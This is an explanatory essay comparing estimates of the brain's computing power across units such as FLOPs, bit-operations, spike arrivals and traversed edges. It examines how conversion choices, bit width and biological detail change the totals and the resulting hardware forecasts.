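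The sums need more bits than the weights do. Hu and colleagues found that Nvidia's chip behaves as if it adds 4-bit products in groups of 64 and rounds each group's total to a 32-bit number. If all the numbers share one scale, though, the exact sum of 64 NVFP4 products fits in just 15 bits, and the sum of 3,000 fits in 20. By the earlier gate counts, a 4-bit integer multiplication takes 64 bit-operations and a 32-bit addition takes 157, so the addition can account for most of the bit-operations in a "4-bit" multiply-add.

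A spiking neuron needs a narrower sum because it adds weights rather than products and receives few inputs at any moment. In the worked case, about 30 spikes arrive within one 20-millisecond membrane time constant. Ten bits can hold the exact sum of 30 NVFP4 weights, before allowing for the extra bits that short time steps require. Adding a 4-bit or 5-bit weight to a total of 10 to 16 bits therefore represents a spike's arrival better than a 4-bit operation does.

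Ternary networks and synapses both replace multiplication with addition, but they differ in which value is more precise. The converted Qwen3-4B has coarse weights and 16-bit activations, whereas a synapse receives a single-bit spike and has a finer weight. Success with 1.6-bit weights and 16-bit activations therefore doesn't show that 1.6-bit weights would be enough when the signals are spikes.

A rounded weight also differs from a random release because its error is the same at every use. Training can adjust the other weights to cancel a fixed error, but not an unpredictable one. The success of 4-bit networks is therefore evidence of how many bits a stored weight needs, but little evidence of how much release noise a network can tolerate. It doesn't justify assigning each transmission the 0.2 bits that a single noisy release conveys.

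Training a network requires more precise numbers than running it, even in networks that engineers describe as 4-bit. Nvidia's researchers kept a 32-bit main copy of every weight, along with 32-bit records that guide the updates. The next value above 3 in NVFP4 is 4, so adding 0.001 to a weight stored as 3 would have no effect without a more precise copy to accumulate such changes. This is consistent with the finding that the backward pass tolerates rounding better, because individual corrections can be imprecise as long as their errors average out. The total still has to be precise enough to register each small correction.

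In a language model, these fine updates add little arithmetic, and their main burden is memory. Hu and colleagues kept a main copy of the weights at 16 bits each and updated it once every 6.3 million tokens, so each weight was used millions of times per update. For 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 4-bit weights take 150 terabytes, and a 32-bit copy takes another 1,200 terabytes.

A brain may adjust its synapses much more often than that. If a program updated a 32-bit copy of the weight at every spike arrival, that would add 157 bit-operations to the 77 needed to add a 5-bit weight to a 16-bit voltage. Updating a 7-bit counter, like the one Pfeil's synapses would need, would add only 32. In real synapses, the enzyme CaMKII, which adds up calcium signals, may play a similar role. Measuring spine size would miss that running total, so the 4.7 bits may cover what a synapse uses to transmit but only part of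 what it uses to learn.

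## Why published estimates in different units disagree

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* summarizes published estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. The highest comes from treating protein tubes inside each neuron as fast computers. But even estimates based on spikes arriving at synapses differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Much of that gap comes from how researchers converted spikes into FLOPs, bits or other units.

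### Six units for the same brain

The table applies six units to the worked case of the standard calculation, in which 1.5 × 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second.

| Unit | What one unit is | What it leaves out | Worked case, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operation | Processing one spike arrival | How much arithmetic that takes | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Traversed edge | One signal crossing one connection | Everything the receiver does with it | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
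| FLOP | One addition or multiplication | Bit width and memory access | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| MAC | One multiplication and one addition | Bit width and memory access | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bit-operation | One logic step on single bits | Moving and storing the bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bit of information | One yes-or-no choice | Any work done on it | 6 × 10¹¹ to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |

The first four numbers match only because each arrival takes one addition, or one MAC, in this model. At Carlsmith's high-end allowance of 100 FLOPs per arrival, the FLOP row would rise to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ and the first two rows would stay the same. The bit-operation row assumes the program adds a 5-bit weight to a 16-bit voltage, which takes 77 logic steps.

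Bits of information are the least reliable unit to convert into operations, because they measure data rather than computation. The low figure counts each neuron's spikes once, at 6.2 bits per second per neuron. The high figure counts 5 bits at every synapse a spike reaches, so it counts the same spike thousands of times.

Converting between units can hide a change in the underlying biological estimate, as Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures show. *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2012) lists his 1998 figure as 3.6 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. His later figure, 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, is numerically about 17 times larger because he assumed a third as many spike arrivals but allowed about 50 FLOPs for each one.

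### One FLOP or two

The standard calculation counts only one FLOP per spike arrival because it treats spikes as all-or-nothing. Each spike is represented as 1, and multiplying a weight by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the program only has to add the weight.

The count rises to two FLOPs per arrival if something has to scale the weight first, such as short-term plasticity, or if the input is a graded value instead of a spike. Hardware can also raise it to two, because AI chips have circuits that perform a multiplication and an addition together (a MAC), and manufacturers count both. A chip advertised at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes 5 × 10¹⁴ MACs a second, so a program that needs only the additions gets 5 × 10¹⁴ a second. Comparing a brain estimate of one FLOP per arrival with such a chip's advertised rate therefore requires doubling the estimate, to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the worked case.

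### Freitas and Bostrom

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who co-wrote the 2012 paper, made a much simpler estimate in 1996. He counted one bit for each signal at each synapse, which gave 10¹⁴ bits per second, then divided by 64 because computers often handle numbers as 64-bit words. The result was about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Bostrom also counted signals at synapses, but he multiplied by 5 bits per signal and called the product operations.

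| | Freitas | Bostrom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Signals per second at each synapse | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Bits per signal | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bits per operation | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Operations per second | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 160,000 |

The first three rows describe the brain, and together they account for a factor of 500. The next two rows describe only the conversion, and they account for a factor of 320. (Bostrom writes his product as 10¹⁷, which narrows the gap between the published figures to about 64,000.)

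Both conversions are wrong. Dividing by 64 assumes that one FLOP can process 64 spikes. A 64-bit word can store 64 spikes, and a computer can compare two such words in one step, but each spike arrives at a synapse with its own weight. Adding 64 different weights to the right voltages takes 64 additions. Freitas's later book *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives figures of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ bits per second and about 10⁸ operations per second for 1998 desktop computers, a ratio of 10 to 100 bits per operation. That ratio measures how much data a computer handles in each operation, not how many spikes it can process.

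Multiplying by 5 overcounts the operations. Five bits are enough to specify one of 32 strengths, but a computer can add a 5-bit number in one operation. If Bostrom's operations were steps on single bits, 5 would be too few, because adding two 5-bit numbers takes 22 such steps.

If each signal arriving at a synapse counts as one addition, Freitas's estimate comes to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and Bostrom's to 5 × 10¹⁶. The remaining factor of 500 is a disagreement about biology, though part of it may be another difference in counting. Bostrom explains that his 100 signals a second correspond to a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, and that an unoptimized simulation with a resolution of 1 millisecond would require ten times as many operations. His figure is therefore a clock-driven count, in which every synapse is updated every 10 milliseconds even if real neurons fire far less often.

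These conversions affected forecasts of when computers would match the brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, which roughly matched the brain by Freitas's figure but was about 67,000 times too slow by Bostrom's. Bostrom assumed that computing speed doubled every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, the factor of 320 from the conversion alone moves the forecast date by 8 to 12 years.

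### Nerve impulses and analog additions

The computer scientist Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, thought that neither FLOPs nor computer instructions suited the brain, and made three estimates in units of his own. For the first, he multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second, which converts easily to 10¹⁶ spike arrivals per second.

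Merkle's second estimate measures how far nerve impulses travel. Many axons have a fatty covering with a gap, called a node of Ranvier, about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Merkle called each jump a Ranvier op and calculated that it uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If the brain uses 10 watts for useful work, it can produce at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. A person can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to pass through at most 100 synapses in sequence. He assumed that the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time. That makes one synapse per millimetre, which is also the length of a jump, so one jump equals one synapse operation.

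That conversion rate of one synapse per millimetre leaves out branching. A spike reaches thousands of synapses along the branches of a single axon, but in his example Merkle counts only the 100 synapses in a chain from neuron to neuron. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 3,000 synapses would need 3 metres of axon. Even at a thickness of only 0.3 micrometres, 10¹¹ such axons would fill about 21 litres, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.5 litres. Synapses must therefore be much closer together, so 2 × 10¹⁵ is not a reliable upper limit on synapse operations.

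The third estimate starts from the retina. Merkle assumed that each of the retina's million output cells compares the light at one spot with the light around it, and that this takes about 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁰ additions a second for the retina. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many cells, so scaling up by that ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions a second for the whole brain.

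These additions convert directly into FLOPs but not into synaptic operations, because they measure the arithmetic a programmer would need for the retina's task, regardless of how many synapses the retina uses. Comparing Merkle's first and third estimates would imply 100 to 10,000 synapse operations for each useful addition. Bostrom noticed a similar gap between his own figure and Hans Moravec's retina-based figure of 10¹⁴, and suggested that redundancy might explain it. Recordings from the visual cortex support reducing the neuron count by a factor of at most about ten, so redundancy may not explain the whole gap. The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain, or do more than the task Merkle attributed to it.

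### Bits per second

Martins and colleagues estimated how much data tiny robots would have to transmit if one sat at every synapse and recorded its electrical activity. They calculated 4.31 × 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second and 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, or about 12.8 bits per arrival.

The bits come from the timing of spikes and from their shape. Timing supplies between 3 and 4 bits per spike. Martins and colleagues multiplied this by 3.5, based on evidence that a spike's exact shape also carries information. In one example, a neuron firing ten times a second conveyed about 50 bits per second through timing alone and about 200 when shape was included.

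This estimate is reasonable for a recording system, which has to transmit whatever it measures, but it is much too high as a measure of distinct information because all the synapses on an axon receive the same spikes. The paper acknowledges this duplication. Its figures for the cortex imply about 7,800 synapses per neuron, so counting each spike once would reduce the cortex's share from 3.9 × 10¹⁶ to about 5 × 10¹² bits per second.

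There is no fixed rate for converting these bits into operations. In their survey of earlier work, Martins and colleagues converted other people's FLOP/s estimates into bits per second by multiplying by 32, the number of bits in a standard floating-point number. Dividing their own bit rate by 32 gives 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or less than half a FLOP per spike arrival. It is better to use their count of spike arrivals instead of the bits, which gives 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if each arrival counts as one FLOP.

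That count is probably too high as well. The paper uses firing rates for neurons under stimulation, which implies that the average synapse in the cortex receives more than 18 spikes a second. Even a tenth of that rate would use more energy than the whole brain consumes, according to Peter Lennie's calculation.

### Traversed edges

Computers also have to move data, and a benchmark called Graph 500 tests how fast they do it. The computer explores a huge random network of points and links, working outward from a starting point, and its score is the number of links it crosses per second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). In 2015, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applied this unit to the brain by treating neurons as points and synapses as links:

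1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Each traversed edge is one spike arrival, so it converts to one synaptic operation. This assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a signal in the benchmark. One of the page's authors expected any difference to be less than a factor of two. Points in the benchmark have an average of 32 links each, while neurons have several thousand, but AI Impacts expected this to have little effect on the time per link.

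The conversion to FLOPs is much weaker. In a sample of eight supercomputers, the median machine crossed 1.9 billion links a second for every trillion FLOP/s. AI Impacts used that ratio to convert the brain's TEPS into 0.9–33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but said it had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio. The calculation counts each spike arrival as about 530 FLOPs because supercomputers of that time had a lot of arithmetic capacity for each link they could cross. The result therefore estimates how large such a supercomputer would have to be to deliver spikes as fast as a brain does, not how much arithmetic the brain's spikes require.

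### The estimates in one unit

Spike arrivals per second are the best common unit for these estimates, since most of them counted arrivals before converting to something else.

| Estimate | Published figure, per second | Spike arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 1.6 × 10¹² FLOPs | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom | 10¹⁷ operations | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Merkle, from synapses | 10¹⁶ synapse operations | 10¹⁶ |
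| Merkle, from energy | 2 × 10¹⁵ Ranvier ops | No reliable conversion |
| Merkle, from the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions | No conversion |
| Martins and colleagues | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| AI Impacts | 0.9–33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The published estimates, in their different units, range from 10¹² to more than 3 × 10¹⁷. Counting only the spikes that arrive at synapses each second narrows the range to between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁶, a factor of about 2,800. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed firing rate, which varies from 0.1 to 100 spikes a second.

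### Matching a brain to a chip

A chip's FLOP/s rating depends on the number format. The middle column below gives Nvidia's specified rates for the B200, a data-centre processor announced in 2024. The last column gives how many B200s would be needed for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

| Format | FLOP/s per chip | Chips for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 8 × 10¹³ | over 1,200 |
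| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 44 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 22 |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 11 |

The first two rows differ so much because the chip multiplies grids of low-precision numbers on special circuits but does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose units. Nvidia's headline figures are often twice as high again because the company assumes that half of the weights are zero and that the chip can skip them. The 10¹⁴ FLOP/s usually quoted for the older V100 is also a 16-bit rate for these special circuits. With 32-bit numbers, the V100 reaches only about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a tenth of the worked case.

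Carlsmith doesn't state a bit width for his range, so it could correspond to 11 chips or more than 1,200. He chose FLOP/s mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed that unit for a study of how much computing AI training would take. His estimates don't assume that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP.

In online forum debates about one estimate, some commenters argue that integer operations would be a better unit. Synapses have low precision, they say, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of one spike a second needs about 10¹⁴ integer operations per second and no floating-point operations. Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020, can perform over 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations a second on 250 watts. At that efficiency, the brain's operations would take about 20 watts, the same power the brain uses. Another participant had calculated 200 kilowatts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the efficiency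 of supercomputers, about 5 × 10⁹ FLOPs per joule.

The number of operations per spike accounts for a factor of ten between these results, and the energy per operation accounts for a factor of 1,000. Little of that 1,000 comes from using integers rather than floating-point numbers. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while the A100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that half of the weights are zero. Nvidia's later H100 has the same listed rate for 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers. The commenters are right that 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic is more than a synapse needs, but stating the bit width would correct this just as well as changing to integers.

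Any of these peak rates will also overstate the chip's usable speed. The B200 can read about 8 × 10¹² bytes from memory per second, so it has to perform more than 500 8-bit operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Language models can come close to this ratio when they process many words at once, because they reuse each weight, but a spike arrival uses its weight only once. In the worked case, one B200 has about 15 times the arithmetic capacity that the additions need at 8 bits, but reading the weights fast enough would take 19 B200s.

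### How engineers count synaptic operations now

Engineers face the same problem of units when they compare spiking networks with ordinary ones. NeuroBench (2025), a set of shared tests for brain-inspired algorithms and chips, therefore reports several counts. The dense count includes every connection, even if its input or weight is zero. The effective count leaves out connections where either is zero, and lists multiply-accumulates (MACs) separately from accumulates, which are additions without a multiplication. An operation is an accumulate if the input is binary, like a spike, and a MAC if it is graded.

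Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 100 outputs, 10% of each input's weights are zero, and 50 of the inputs spike in a given step. The dense count is 100,000 operations. The effective count is 50 × 90 = 4,500 accumulates, or 4,500 FLOPs. If the 50 active inputs had graded values instead, the effective count would be 4,500 MACs, or 9,000 FLOPs.

The dense count suits hardware that has to process zeros, and the effective count suits hardware that can skip them. In the worked case with 1-millisecond ticks, the two counts differ by a factor of 2,000, the same as the difference between clock-driven and event-driven counting. Neither count includes how many bits each operation handles, so a brain estimate in NeuroBench's terms would also need to include a bit width.

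## How much each choice moves the total

The table starts from 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second and changes one conversion choice at a time. This base assumes 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike per second. Counting one addition per arrival gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The last three rows use bit-operations because bit width doesn't affect a FLOP count.

| Choice | Setting | Operations per second | Factor |
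|---|---|---|---|
| When to count | At each arrival | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| | Every millisecond | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 |
| | Every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 |
| FLOPs per arrival | 1 | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| | 40 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 40 |
| | 100 | 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| Failed releases | Add the average effect at every arrival | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| | Count successful releases only | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 0.25 |
| | Make a random draw at every arrival | 7.25 × 10¹⁴ | 7.25 |
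| Units | One per neuron | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| | One per pool of ten neurons | 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| Width of each addition | 32 bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations | 1 |
| | 8 bits | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations | 0.24 |
| | 4 bits | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations | 0.11 |

Clock-driven counting increases the total the most, and the increase is larger when neurons fire less often. At one spike every ten seconds, 1-millisecond ticks would multiply the total by 10,000 instead of 1,000. Some neurons might also need much shorter ticks. Carlsmith mentions cells in the owl's auditory system that detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Ten-microsecond ticks at every synapse would raise the base to 10¹⁹, although he suspects such cells are rare or combine many less precise inputs.

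Electrical synapses are channels that join two neurons directly and pass small voltage changes continuously, so a program has to update them at every tick and can't use event-driven counting. With 1-millisecond ticks, adding 10¹¹ of them to the base, one for every 1,000 chemical synapses, would double the total. Carlsmith guesses that they don't add much, mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

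An addition takes 9 times as much work at 32 bits as at 4 bits, and a multiplication takes 92 times as much, so bit width matters most in models that use multiplication.

The table leaves out the neurons. Running Izhikevich's model for 10¹¹ neurons at 1-millisecond steps takes 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 13 times as much as the synapses in the base case. With the neurons included, counting 100 FLOPs per arrival multiplies the total by 8 instead of 100, and leaving out failed releases lowers it by only 5%.

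### What the cushion of 100 FLOPs covers

Carlsmith's high-end figure of 100 FLOPs per arrival starts with Sarpeshkar's 40 for the rise and fall of a synapse's response. Carlsmith added the other 60 to cover anything he missed, including the possibility that the brain controls random release in some complicated way. He describes his low and high values as "neither principled nor fully independent", and says he began with one FLOP and noted that 10 to 100 times that would cover various complications.

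The allowance of 100 operations is more than enough to cover what neuroscientists know about transmission. A random draw takes about 7 operations and short-term plasticity about 11, which brings the total to about 58 when added to Sarpeshkar's 40. A program that keeps shared running totals for each neuron could avoid most of those 40.

Learning has a separate allowance with the same upper limit. Carlsmith compares several models of how a brain might learn:

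- A Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.
- Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation of a network that doesn't learn.
- Benna and Fusi's model gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning doesn't erase old memories. His very uncertain estimate is 2 to 30 times the computation of a model with one variable per synapse.

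All three fit within 100 FLOPs if the model without learning uses one FLOP per arriving spike. If it uses 40, a thirtyfold increase for learning brings the total to 1,200 FLOPs. The linked variables in Benna and Fusi's model might also need updating between spikes, in which case operations would again have to be counted per time step rather than per spike.

Other proposals go well beyond the allowance. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil budgeted 1,000 calculations per arrival to cover interactions in the dendrites, which Carlsmith counts under the neuron's firing decision instead. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses. Neither proposal shows that 100 FLOPs is too few, but the allowance can't cover mechanisms on that scale.

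### Factors that overlap

Multiplying the largest factors for timing, FLOPs per arrival and release gives 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, but this counts some of the same work more than once. The next table lists five pairs of choices whose factors can't simply be multiplied.

| Pair of choices | Product of the two factors | Factor without the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1-millisecond ticks, 40 FLOPs per arrival | 40,000 | about 2,000 |
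| 100 FLOPs per arrival, random draws | 725 | 100 |
| Pools of ten, successful releases only | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Pools of ten, 1-millisecond ticks | 100 | 10 to 20 |
| Pools of ten, 4-bit additions | 0.011 | 0.017 |

In the first pair, Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs are assumed to mean two operations per millisecond for 20 milliseconds. On that assumption, a program that already updates every synapse each millisecond needs two operations per update, and adding another 40 for each arriving spike counts the response twice. In the second pair, the margin of 100 FLOPs already includes random neurotransmitter release.

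Pooling neurons changes how much the other choices affect the total. If each axon contacts all ten neurons in a pool, one addition replaces ten synapses, and the program can skip that addition only if all ten synapses fail. At a release probability of 0.25, that happens 6% of the time, so skipping failures saves almost nothing instead of cutting the count fourfold. Under clock-driven counting, pools of ten cut the number of connections by a factor of 100, so they save more than in the main table. Averaging ten neurons can also add up to 1.7 bits of precision, so a pooled signal needs about 6 bits rather than the 4 needed for a single neuron's.

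We can safely multiply the number of arrivals, the FLOPs per arrival and the bit-operations per FLOP together, because they measure different things as long as additions and multiplications are counted separately.

### Low, middle and high combinations

The next table shows three combinations of choices that are consistent with the evidence. All three use 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second, as before, and count synaptic work only when a spike arrives.

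| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per arrival | 1 | 11, with short-term plasticity | 100 |
| Units | Pools of ten | Neurons | Neurons |
| Work per unit | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | Izhikevich model, 1 ms steps | Hodgkin–Huxley model, 0.1 ms steps |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| FLOP/s for neurons or pools | 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **1.1 × 10¹³** | **2.4 × 10¹⁵** | **1.3 × 10¹⁷** |
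| Bit width | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| **Bit-operations per second** | **6 × 10¹⁴** | **2 × 10¹⁸** | **4 × 10²⁰** |

The bit-operation totals assume that the low case uses only additions and that half the FLOPs in the other two cases are multiplications. The high case is about 12,000 times the low one in FLOP/s but about 600,000 times in bit-operations, so a FLOP/s range with no stated bit width leaves out a further factor of about 50.

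The low case is the most fragile because it depends on fully connected pools and on tasks that tolerate the averaging. The high case leaves out clock-driven counting at synapses, since shared running totals can produce the same voltages with far fewer operations. If synapses needed an update every millisecond even without a spike, that would add at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly doubling the high total and multiplying the middle one by more than 40.

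### Uncertainty about the brain itself

The number of synapses and the average firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, though the factor for the firing rate is a hundred if 10 spikes a second is possible. Of the two, only the number of synapses affects a clock-driven count. Both affect an event-driven count, but they may not be independent, because synapses and spikes use the same energy supply. Carlsmith notes that 10,000 synapses per neuron might not be compatible with the higher firing rates.

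Ten times as many arrivals would multiply the low total by 9, the middle total by 5 and the high total by only 1.7, because work at the neurons makes up most of the high total. So better measurements of firing rates would narrow a simple estimate a lot but a detailed one very little.

The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and it uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. Leaving it out would cut the neuron updates in the middle case from 1.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but might remove a much smaller share of the synapses. A few people live without a cerebellum, some reportedly with little effect on their intelligence. Carlsmith still counts it, because tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend on it.

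### The choice of biological detail

The level of biological detail can change the total far more than any conversion choice. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They estimated the computation needed to simulate a human brain in real time at different levels:

| What the program simulates | Number of parts | FLOPs per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
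|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Small molecules used in metabolism | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁷ |
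| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

These figures are rough, and two of them look wrong. The roadmap gives 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons, but its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹. For electrical activity, it assigns each compartment 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond but then multiplies by 10,000 steps a second. If the 1,000 FLOPs cover a whole millisecond, the result should be 10²¹.

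Every row assumes a clock-driven program, so part of the apparent increase with biological detail comes from the conversion. If the program processed the 10¹⁵ connections between spiking neurons only when a spike arrived, at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the connections would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at most ten times the figure for populations of neurons. Updating the neurons themselves would add about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with Izhikevich's model.

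Changing the counting method can't explain the lower rows in the same way, because molecules interact all the time, but the size of the time step still matters a great deal. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram's estimate of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a molecular simulation of the brain. The roadmap, which assumes 10¹⁵ steps a second, gives 10⁴³ FLOP/s, more than ten trillion times as much.

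Few researchers think that matching the brain requires simulating single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus on the level of detail needed appeared to fall somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The participants were probably not typical of neuroscientists, and they were judging what emulation requires. For matching the brain's task performance, Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details an emulation needs is a central, unresolved question, and that settling it will take both experiments and modelling.

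### How recent papers use the figures

Papers that use a figure for the brain's computation usually take it from an earlier estimate, along with that estimate's conversion choices. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence might exist by 2050. One of its methods divides the computing power available to run such systems by the amount each needs. For a mind on the scale of a human brain, Shiller uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

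That figure corresponds to event-driven synapses, average release effects and one unit per neuron. It is Carlsmith's best-guess median, not the result of one calculation, but using 10 FLOPs per arrival in the base case would give the same number. Shiller also mentions a different method, which counts one FLOP for each neuron or connection every time it could fire. Applied to connections with 1-millisecond ticks, this method would give a clock-driven count of at least 10¹⁷, or 100 times the adopted figure.

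Shiller discusses the problem of precision and then sets it aside. The paper estimates that chipmakers produce the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia Blackwell processors a year, with a combined peak of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, less than the 16-bit rate the paper lists for a B200. If each brain-sized mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one year's chips could run 13 million. At the paper's 8-bit rate, which fits Carlsmith's guess about precision, the same chips could run 45 million.

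The choice of brain figure can also decide whether computing power limits the number of digital minds. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world has 3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s of AI computing power in 2050. If 0.1% of that ran digital minds, the top of the range the paper considers most plausible, it would support about 32 million minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 3.2 billion at 10¹³, or 325,000 at 10¹⁷. The paper's median forecast of demand is 1.3 billion minds, so computing power would be the limit at 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ but not at 10¹³. This comparison applies only to minds that need as much computing power as a human brain, and simpler minds would need less.

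In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) asks how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support. The paper uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in most places and up to 10¹⁸ in one. Its central figure uses event-driven counting, with events at synapses counted as FLOPs. The paper gives no bit width and doesn't mention failed releases or pooling.

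Sharma attributes the hundredfold range to biology. Counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding dendrites, slow chemical signals and glia raises the total. Dendrites might well raise it, but Carlsmith guessed that slow signals and glia would add little. Choosing between 1 and 100 FLOPs per spike arrival also produces a hundredfold range, even if the biology stays the same. Sharma also gives a synapse 4.7 distinguishable states, whereas Bartol and colleagues found 4.7 bits, or about 26 states. This error hardly matters, because Sharma uses the figure only for a rough estimate of the brain's memory.

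By Sharma's figures, all the energy humanity uses could support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s on current hardware, or 2 billion brains at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Shiller's estimate of 10¹⁵ would raise that to 20 billion, more than twice the number of people alive. Bit width could matter as much as this tenfold difference. In Sharma's table of hardware efficiency, the same chip performs ten times as many operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, though Shiller's chip speeds imply a ratio of only four.

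Sharma's conclusion that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current AI hardware depends entirely on the conversion. Sharma puts the hardware at 10¹² FLOPs per joule. Dividing 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts gives the brain a large advantage, but at the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would get only 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per joule, half as many as the hardware.

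*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain alongside computer chips at an even higher figure, apparently 10¹⁸ operations per second, judging by the units for the chips. It labels the chips with number formats such as "FP16" or "INT8" but gives none for the brain. The brain figures in these three papers thus differ by a factor of 1,000.

### What a tenfold change does to a date

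A tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power delays the date at which hardware matches it by the time hardware takes to improve tenfold. If hardware improves by a factor *g* each year, the delay is

years = log 10 / log g

Shiller, drawing on 2025 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, says that the computing performance a dollar buys has been rising by about 30% a year. At that rate the delay is log 10 / log 1.3, or 8.8 years. Other measures of growth give different answers:

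| What grows | Rate | Delay for a tenfold change | Delay across 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 30% a year | 8.8 years | 35 years |
| Performance per unit of energy | 40% a year | 6.8 years | 27 years |
| Nvidia's total output of computing power | Doubles every 10 months | 2.8 years | 11 years |
| Computation in the largest AI training runs | 3.5 times a year | 1.8 years | 7 years |

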